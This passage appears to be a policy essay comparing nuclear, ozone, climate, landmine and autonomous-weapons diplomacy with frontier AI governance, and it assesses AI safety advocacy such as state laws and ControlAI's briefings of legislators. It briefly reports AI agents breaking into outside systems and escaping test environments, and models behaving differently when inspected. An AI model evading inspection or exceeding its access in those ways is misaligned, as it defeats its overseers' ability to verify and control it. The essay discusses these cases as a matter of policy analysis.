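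Officials nevertheless distrusted Pugwash. American critics called it a Communist front and Soviet hardliners said it served Western imperialism, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official advisory board on arms control from holding separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Communist governments controlled who could attend from their countries. The organisers broke with Eaton because his friendship with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made them look partisan, and they were constantly short of money afterwards. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American branch thought it needed $50,000 for 1963 (roughly half a million dollars today) and had about half that amount in most years.

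The manifesto's one clear effect was on scientists. It called for a conference, and its signatories helped to organise one. Its effect on governments is much harder to establish. Heads of state began sending the conferences messages of support in the 1960s, but such messages are weak evidence of influence. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced some decisions directly. They warn that informal talks are difficult to assess and that many relevant documents are still secret. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, refer to Pugwash's "modest impact on world politics".

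### Fallout, Pauling's petition and the 1963 treaty

Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had signed the manifesto, tried to alarm the public instead. In 1957 he began collecting scientists' signatures on a petition for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. He submitted it to the United Nations in January 1958 on behalf of himself and 9,234 others, according to the catalogue of his papers at Oregon State University. Time magazine reported that 11,021 scientists from 49 countries eventually signed.

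Pauling could point to a harm that was already happening. Nuclear tests scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance the body stores in bones and teeth much as it stores calcium. Researchers in St Louis measured the strontium-90 in children's milk teeth and reported in 1961 that children born in the mid-1950s had absorbed more than those born a few years earlier. Parents could object to this without understanding nuclear strategy. Scientists also publicly disputed official assurances that fallout posed little danger.

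Pauling sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. He stated without qualification that more tests would mean more children with serious defects, although Time pointed out that the genetic effect of fallout was still an open question. His petition also did not mention inspections, so like the petition against superintelligence, it was easy to sign but gave a government no reason to believe that its rival would comply.

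The US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and demanded the names of the people who had gathered signatures. He refused because he expected the senators to use the list for reprisals (*Anti-Test Campaign*, a newspaper report from the time). By refusing, he risked jail for contempt of Congress (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Linus Carl Pauling*, 1960). The senators did not have him jailed, but in March 1961 they accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" (The Press, *Pro-Soviet Bias*, 1961).

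The two superpowers paused their tests in 1958 and resumed them in 1961. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. It exempts underground tests because of a dispute about how to detect them, since an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data at a technical conference in the late 1950s. Haas's theory of epistemic communities assumes that experts share standards of evidence, but these scientists did not. Washington wanted many inspections on Soviet territory, and Moscow would not allow them.

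Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, credits public pressure with both the 1958 pause and the 1963 treaty, according to a Wilson Center summary of one of his talks. In *Looking Back*, he also writes that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave new impetus to the negotiations, and that Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev, played a critical part. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* says the Pugwash meetings laid the groundwork for the treaty, and Karnofsky notes that people closely involved in the negotiations gave Pugwash credit.

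The treaty's terms don't settle the argument. The treaty stopped the tests that frightened people, as Wittner's account would predict, but those were also the tests that each side could most easily detect. Public alarm probably helped to end the fallout, but the arms race continued, and both superpowers went on to explode more bombs underground than they ever had in the open.

### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

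In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Some American scientists thought these defences would make war more likely. A country facing them would build more warheads to get through. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to attack first, because its defences would then have to stop only the few missiles its enemy had left.

Evangelista and colleagues write that Soviet scientists did not accept this at first, and that their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them. The Americans made their case at Pugwash conferences and at smaller meetings that grew out of them. For the scientists to have influenced Soviet policy this way, the Soviet participants had to change their minds and take the argument to their leaders, and the leaders had to act on it. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

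There is good evidence that some participants changed their minds. Americans who met the head of the Soviet delegation in January 1964 found him deeply sceptical, but more sympathetic later that year. By 1967 a leading Soviet scientist was arguing for limits on missile defence at a conference where a Soviet military official argued against them.

What these scientists told the leadership is less certain. They had the necessary connections, and Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash for many years, believed that two of them, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, had shaped Soviet policy (Spencer, in *The impact of Pugwash*). In 1972, Millionshchikov wrote a report on Pugwash's work, which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found in a Moscow archive. The report is one of the most valuable sources on the subject, but Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support,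 so he had a motive to make the conferences look important.

The Soviet leaders had other reasons to act. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had made the same case directly to the Soviet premier in 1967. Moscow wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington, and may already have doubted that missile defences would work, in which case it lost little by giving them up. Soviet negotiators repeated the American scientists' reasoning, but they may have done so only because Americans would like to hear it.

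The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each, later reduced to one. *Arms control physics*, an article in Physics Today, says the scientists' contacts contributed to the treaty. That modest claim is well supported. Kubbig (1998) similarly describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers, but finds limits to what they could do. Showing that the treaty would not have existed without them would require records of the Soviet leaders' private discussions, few of which are available.

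### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The disagreement about underground tests was still unresolved in August 1985, when the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's tests, hoping the United States would follow. President Reagan refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban, according to a July 1986 newspaper report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a group of scientists who set out to show that verification was possible. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences place seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev,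 got his government's approval over a weekend. The two organisations signed an agreement on 28 May, and on 9 July American seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan.

Their instruments could record higher frequencies than seismologists normally use to study earthquakes. When a distant earthquake coincided with a small Soviet nuclear test in 1979, the earthquake dominated a Norwegian recording at lower frequencies, but the test stood out clearly at higher ones. The permanent instruments in Kazakhstan were to go into boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) said they would detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. The team also set off chemical explosions nearby to learn how well the rock carried the signal.

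The Soviet military strongly opposed the project. Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010) uses Kremlin documents to show that Velikhov won permission only by agreeing to switch off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed. This let the Americans study the rock without recording Soviet nuclear tests. In the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated the day the first station opened, the party's Central Committee approved the work and told its propaganda department to publicise it.

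US officials were divided over the project. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, publicly criticised it. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring device. But Physics Today reported that the Commerce Department quickly approved the export of the equipment, and the NRDC said it had received quiet help from inside the government. According to a later Physics Today article, some officials liked such private ventures because independent scientists could act as "scouts" and try out ideas that a government did not want to be seen considering.

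On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The NRDC says its project led to the vote, because moderate members saw the project as a sign that Moscow's attitude to verification had changed. The timing and the size of the tests the House was willing to ban fit that account, but the NRDC was describing its own success. Congress dropped the measure that autumn in negotiations between the House and the Senate, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

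Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in October 1992 and told the government to negotiate a full ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. It still isn't in force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

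The Kremlin documents come closest in this history to proving influence. They show that a scientist persuaded the Soviet government to open a secret area to foreigners against its military's wishes, but not that he persuaded Gorbachev to stop testing, since the Soviet moratorium was already nine months old when the scientists signed their agreement. The American moratorium came six years after the demonstration, and the Soviet Union had collapsed by then. Proof that a ban could be verified removed one American objection, but the administration had other reasons to keep testing.

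Velikhov's access also had limits. In February 1987 he proposed letting Americans see a secret laser site that the Pentagon had described as a threat to satellites. Party leaders refused within five days. According to Hoffman, their staff had warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was. Velikhov took a group of Americans there in July 1989, after the political mood had changed.

### How much credit historians give the scientists

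Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), makes the most detailed case that the scientists influenced Moscow. He used Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials, and concluded that foreign scientists and their Soviet colleagues "at times" played a crucial role (Evangelista). They gave a closed government information and ideas it would otherwise have lacked, and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones.

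Wittner writes about mass protest, mainly in the West. According to Bone's *Peace through Protest?*, Wittner thinks historians have never properly credited the disarmament movement for helping to avert a third world war. He argues that demonstrations in Europe and the United States in the early 1980s made Reagan's pro-nuclear language a political liability. Reagan then gave up plans to deploy the neutron bomb in Europe and came to favour eliminating a whole class of missiles.

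After the Cold War, when the protests had faded, the Senate rejected the full test ban and President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Wittner attributes both decisions to a lack of public pressure (Wilson Center). They fit his theory, but they also fit one in which protest hardly mattered, because the Soviet collapse had removed the rival that made those treaties worth having for many American politicians.

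Many observers take that second view and give Reagan's administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. Physics Today's favourable review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges that anyone who credits outside movements risks being accused of revisionism. Mark Kramer, the editor of the Journal of Cold War Studies, makes a different criticism, calling the goal of a world without nuclear weapons "deeply misguided". He may be right, but an objection to the movement's goal doesn't show that the movement lacked influence.

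In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista found that disarmament advocates had considerable success with Soviet policy in the 1980s, when the state restricted what they could do. After 1989 they could campaign much more freely but achieved less. A likely reason is that a few people made the decisions in the 1980s, so a scientist who convinced one of them could change policy.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

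Von Hippel and colleagues want young scientists to build similar international networks for today's "existential challenges". They admit that the governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists, but add that few people predicted Gorbachev's reforms either. Karnofsky, then head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, found a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced international politics. He was more doubtful that donors could repeat the success, because he could hardly imagine leading scientists struggling to raise $500,000 a year for such conferences now.

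| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds them | A few governments | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| What outsiders can measure | Fallout and shock waves, often from another country | Little, unless the developer gives them access |
| Scientists' access to leaders | Close in Moscow, and at times in Washington | Good in several capitals, but the White House rejects international governance |
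| Harm that people could already see | Sick fishermen, strontium-90 in children's teeth | AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems |
| Speed of change | Years between major new weapons | Months between major new models |

If Karnofsky is right about money, AI advocates lack a government partner, which is harder to get than funding. The 1986 project worked as well as it did because the leader of one superpower already wanted a ban and needed foreigners to confirm that he was serious. No government with leading AI developers has made a comparable offer. China, which says it is open to international oversight, might come closest if it invited foreign evaluators into one of its laboratories to test a model and shut it down. That would be much easier to arrange than a treaty. The Chinese government would certainly use the visit for publicity, as the Soviet leadership did, but American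 legislators could still learn whether the methods work.

Verification methods are the bigger difficulty. Seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders, so other countries can detect them without the testing country's cooperation. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing, and AI models, unlike bombs, can behave differently when they detect that they are being inspected. Nuclear tests were also hard to verify at first. Scientists argued for decades about what their instruments could detect, until better instruments narrowed the dispute. This history is a good argument for the verification research that the Singapore Consensus recommends, even while no government wants to use it.

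Private ownership makes AI development harder to halt than nuclear testing, but it also has some political advantages. A president could stop nuclear tests with an order, and the bombs had no commercial market, whereas AI developers have investors and users who would resist a halt. But a government can license, fine or sue a company under ordinary law, which it could not do to a foreign army. Company heads can also warn the public about their own products, as Altman and Amodei have done, whereas secrecy laws bound the people who built the bombs.

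The nuclear history is less encouraging about what public alarm achieves. The Pacific accident of 1954 made a hidden danger visible, as the Hugging Face break-in did in 2026, but the treaty that followed nine years later dealt with the fallout and did not stop the arms race. AI advocates could similarly win rules that keep agents inside their test environments and require companies to report escapes, while the companies continue to build more capable systems. Such rules would be worth having, as the treaty was, but they would not address the advocates' main fear.

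The pace of AI development makes this outcome more likely. In 1986, the scientists had a working station six weeks after the agreement was signed, so a demonstration can keep up with AI. American legislation came six years later, and a law passed that long after a successful AI demonstration would apply to systems the inspectors had never seen.

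## Climate, ozone, landmines and autonomous weapons as precedents

The Cold War scientists had to persuade two governments, but other precedents that AI advocates cite involved most of the world. The UN's panel on AI is comparable to the climate panel, and its supporters hope that agreed evidence will lead to rules. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines point to treaties that willing states concluded without the great powers, and hope that such a treaty could restrain the absent powers or at least shame them.

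### Expert panels on climate and ozone

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Its scientists review published research in rounds that take several years. Government delegates then go through the summary of each report line by line and must approve every sentence by consensus. A government that has approved the text finds it hard to disown the science later, but reaching consensus can mean cutting material. In 2014, delegates removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of a report on cutting emissions.

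The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and two years later governments signed a climate convention without binding emissions cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

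Some governments acted on the panel's work. In October 2018 the panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. Within days, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. The dates, the wording and the advisers' role all suggest that the report influenced the law, although Britain already had a binding climate target, which the report only helped to strengthen. Other governments openly resisted the report. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it.

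Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer above Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls. Scientists expect the layer to recover by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

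Stronger science does not explain why ozone negotiations led to more action than climate negotiations. Negotiators in Montreal acted before researchers had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's conclusions became much firmer over three decades without matching cuts in emissions.

The order of events explains more, because the Montreal Protocol's expert panels began work after governments had agreed on the first limits. Governments must review those limits at least every four years using the experts' assessments. They can tighten the limits on a listed substance by a two-thirds vote that binds every member, so a new finding can lead directly to stricter law. Climate scientists, by contrast, report to negotiators who decide by consensus, and the UN's AI panel reports to governments that have no AI treaty to tighten.

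Cost was probably the main reason CFCs were easier to limit than fossil fuels. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Spray can manufacturers already had alternatives. Good substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators were not ready in 1987, but the prospect of limits gave companies a reason to develop them. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied more than 80% of the world's energy, and nearly every business and household depended on them.

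Scientists have rarely come closer to changing a company's conduct through these venues than they did with DuPont in March 1988. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an expert panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. But the Montreal Protocol had already capped the market, and DuPont hoped to sell the replacements.

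The United States supported the protocol even though President Reagan generally disliked regulation. His economists found that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than the rules would cost, and American producers, who faced possible limits at home, preferred limits that also applied to their European competitors. The Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0.

Two further provisions brought in the remaining countries. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich members paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch away from CFCs. China and India joined only after the fund was agreed. This precedent should encourage AI advocates who worry that developing countries' demands for money and computing power will crowd out safety, because in the ozone talks funding got developing countries to accept the limits.

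### Treaties without the great powers

In May 1996 a UN conference in Geneva, working by consensus, tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada and other dissatisfied governments then left that forum and worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to negotiate a total ban on antipersonnel mines, which took about a year. The negotiating rules let a two-thirds majority overrule objectors. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the resulting Mine Ban Treaty of 1997.

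Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, but only about a dozen still did by the mid-2020s. Researchers for the campaign to ban landmines counted about 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The count rose to more than 6,000 in 2024, after wars in Ukraine, Myanmar and Syria.

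The treaty also seems to have influenced the United States, an important country outside it. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. In June 2014, however, American diplomats announced at the treaty's review conference that their country would no longer produce or acquire such mines and was looking for ways to join eventually. Three months later, it limited their use to the Korean peninsula. Like their earlier excuses about South Korea, the announcement suggests that American officials recognised the norm against these mines. The effect was fragile, since later administrations changed the policy back and forth, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

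Russia did not feel the same pressure. It has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and its neighbours concluded that they could no longer do without them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026, which reduced the membership to 161. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. A treaty that the great powers have not joined puts little burden on its members only while none of those powers threatens them.

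Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hoped to repeat the landmine campaign's success with a far more important weapon. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and no NATO member has joined. By the end of 2025 the treaty had 74 members, and none had withdrawn. This exceeds Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states, but none of the states critical to nuclear disarmament has joined.

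There is no sign that the ban has reduced any arsenal. All nine nuclear powers were modernising their weapons in 2025, and China's stockpile had more than doubled since the vote, to about 600 warheads. Supporters can point instead to diplomatic statements. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, and that November the G20, which includes six nuclear powers, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". But Russia's threats over Ukraine explain the G20's language at least as well as the treaty does.

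The landmine and nuclear weapons treaties had different results mainly because of the weapons they covered, and their wording mattered little. Generals could replace antipersonnel mines with other weapons and sensors, and the victims were mostly civilians whose injuries were easy to photograph. Nuclear powers believe their survival depends on their arsenals, so they accept foreign disapproval to keep them.

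### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The closest precedent for AI is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI researchers, including Russell and Hassabis, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Governments had already been discussing the subject in Geneva since May 2014. The letter may have helped bring about the formal expert group they created in December 2016, but the Stop Killer Robots coalition had been lobbying them since 2013.

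The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that landmine campaigners abandoned in 1996. It has 128 members, and any of them can block a decision.

Austria and other impatient governments also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Support has barely changed since then. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour in October 2026.

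A vote in favour committed states to little. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva group to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiation", which Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls a modest step. The states that held back matter more. Russia voted against all of the first three resolutions, China abstained on the first two, and the United States supported the first two but voted against the third. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland among the states that abstained in the full Assembly in 2024. These are four of the five countries that later left the Mine Ban Treaty. Fear of Russia makes governments reluctant to give up either landmines or autonomous weapons.

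The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. That left the decision on negotiations to the convention's review conference in November.

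Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules at the conference. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) followed the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
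|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" appear as alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

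Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome. The final text leaves open whether any rules will be legally binding, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States equally, but in his account of the last night, Russia reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Farge reports that the United States also opposed binding rules, but because the talks required consensus, it could leave most of the objections to Russia.

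ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is a small advance, because the old expert group was working only on elements of an instrument and governments have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But Guterres had wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026, and a state that dislikes the result in 2028 can block it.

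No military is known to have given up a weapon because of these talks. The American rule that commanders must keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force dates from 2012, before the talks and the letter. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025.

Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider a process outside the convention. The landmine campaign is an obvious model, and roughly 100 governments would be enough to start. How much their treaty restrained states that didn't join would depend on whether armies value autonomous weapons about as much as mines or as much as nuclear warheads. The comparison with mines is becoming less plausible now that militaries are using autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

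### Which conditions AI meets

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Landmines | Nuclear ban | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits cost producers little | Yes | No, though costs have fallen | Mostly | No | No | Only narrow limits |
| The United States in favour | Yes | On and off | No | No | No | No |
| Outsiders can detect violations | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
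| No single state can block a rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | In the EU, but not in consensus forums |
| Conduct changed | Yes | Slowly | Yes, even among some outsiders | No sign | No sign | First signs under EU law |

Five cases are too few to prove a theory, but they can rule some out. Having few producers does not guarantee success, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. American support is not essential, because the landmine treaty changed conduct without it. Negotiating outside the consensus rule did not help the nuclear ban. The burden of compliance is the condition that best matches the results across all five cases.

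For AI, how much companies and governments would lose depends on what advocates ask for. A halt to more capable models resembles nuclear disarmament, because it would take away what the leading companies sell and what their governments regard as a strategic advantage. A rule that developers must run dangerous tests in sealed environments and report escapes is closer to removing CFCs from spray cans, because companies can comply at moderate expense and each is harmed when a competitor's agents escape.

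Violations of a similar rule for AI would still be hard to detect. In 2018 scientists noticed that concentrations of one banned CFC were falling more slowly than expected. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the Chinese authorities acted. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect an AI agent that has escaped inside a company's network, so the rule would need inspectors or protected whistleblowers.

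The ozone treaty also suggests how a modest rule can be strengthened over time. Its first version only halved CFC use, which would not have saved the ozone layer, but it included regular expert reviews and a way to tighten the limits by majority vote. Advocates who accept a narrow agreement on AI testing could ask for both provisions from the start. The declarations of autumn 2026 cannot be tightened this way because they contain no binding limits.

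## Whether the effort would have achieved more elsewhere

Some people who share the advocates' fears think the time spent on statements and summits would have achieved more elsewhere. While advocates were asking the UN's members for limits on frontier AI, two American states enacted some. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor had signed the similar RAISE Act the month before.

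### The substitution charge

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the fullest case that the effort would have achieved more elsewhere. He thinks advocates try to use middle powers, roughly every capable state except the United States and China, to influence American companies that the advocates cannot reach themselves, and that this does not work. He argues that the US government will not let another country decide what its AI industry does. He also writes that "most powerful decisionmakers on AI haven't even heard of" the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

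The movement has few experienced people and little money, so work in Geneva leaves less of both for other work. Leicht thinks it also harms the movement's reputation, because American advocates have to answer the accusation that they want to import European rules, and governments elsewhere distrust a movement that asks them to use their influence in Washington on the world's behalf. He names no bill or vote that advocates lost for this reason, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

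Another complaint is that statements let governments appear to act. A comment on the LessWrong post *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* contrasts "real" political actions, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money, with "fake" ones, such as signing a vague statement. Britain's government comes close to fitting this description, since Prime Minister Burnham has put his planned international compact ahead of a domestic AI bill. Even a fairly sympathetic early assessment, Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), called the UN's new AI bodies a "symbolic triumph" but "mostly powerless", though it said they could set agendas and establish norms.

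The LessWrong post is by the person who devised the strategy of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, and who accuses AI safety groups of inventing clever projects to avoid telling lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction. The head of CeSIA, one of the organisers of the red lines call, concedes part of this in *The current bottleneck is political will*, a summer 2026 post. About ten organisations, most of which had signed the red lines call, sent an international consultation a text that referred to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, because they feared putting officials off. CeSIA refused to sign it. But the red lines campaign had also removed a detailed explanation of the risks from its FAQ, which CeSIA's head now calls a mistake.

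These critics disagree about what the advocates should do instead. Leicht wants advocates outside the United States to stop trying to influence frontier development and help their governments prepare for misuse and economic upheaval, while ControlAI wants to tell every lawmaker about the risk of extinction. Leicht's objection to the red lines call applies almost equally to ControlAI's work in Britain, because British MPs have little power over developers in California.

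The effort also took little staff time. CeSIA's head counts fewer than five core AI safety organisations that spend even part of their time on UN work other than the Global Dialogue, in a field of about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people. Moving them all to state capitals would not have transformed the campaigns there. The objection is stronger for Bengio and a few other famous scientists, whose time is scarcer and who could have testified to legislatures instead.

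### State laws

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor negotiated to be close to SB 53, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in 2027.

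Both laws are legally binding, the fifth step of influence, which no UN text on AI has reached. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter than SB 53, because it requires outside testing of most frontier models and the fines behind it are far larger. Leicht doubts that the Code gained enough over SB 53 to justify the effort, and expects developers to enlist the US government against any EU rule that becomes burdensome. He wrote before the AI Office gained its powers. The office has since demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic but has not fined anyone, so his prediction remains untested.

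The same advocates had also tried state legislation in California. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which released the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. Bengio and Hinton supported it publicly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 was the second attempt, so the state route also delayed them by a year.

The industry's spending suggests that state AI laws matter. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry-backed groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections to block these laws and punish the lawmakers who push them. No comparable spending against the Global Dialogue has come to light. That doesn't prove the Dialogue is harmless to the companies, since the US government opposes UN rules without any payment from them.

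### Briefing legislators

ControlAI's staff in Britain meet parliamentarians one at a time, explain the risk of extinction from AI and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 of them from Westminster and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three advisers did this work, in an organisation of 9 to 15 people. Of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign, nearly half signed.

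lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they say so. They call the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics, counting sixteen months from December 2024. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* dates the first briefings to September 2024, which makes it about twenty months. That is still quick for three people.

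The signatures led to some parliamentary activity, including two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Sobel also introduced a bill written by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons points out in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. By July Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, was a prominent leader of the campaign, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026).

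A sceptical commenter on the LessWrong post looked up five randomly chosen MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. In the same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about the harm chatbots do to users, almost as many as the 35 who had by then signed the statement. Some signatures may therefore express a general dislike of AI. lgonza also compares ControlAI with Friends of the Earth, which began asking MPs to support a climate law in 2005. 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. That campaign had 120 to 150 staff, so ControlAI's was far cheaper, but it has not led to a law.

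ControlAI also mostly met people with less power than ministers. Over roughly the same period, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers, while ControlAI had about one. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, credits Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with safety advocates for the creation of Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit. If he is right, the advocates' biggest success in Britain came from access to one prime minister. Leicht thinks that approach has stopped working because politicians no longer need advocates to introduce them to AI.

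### Campaign money

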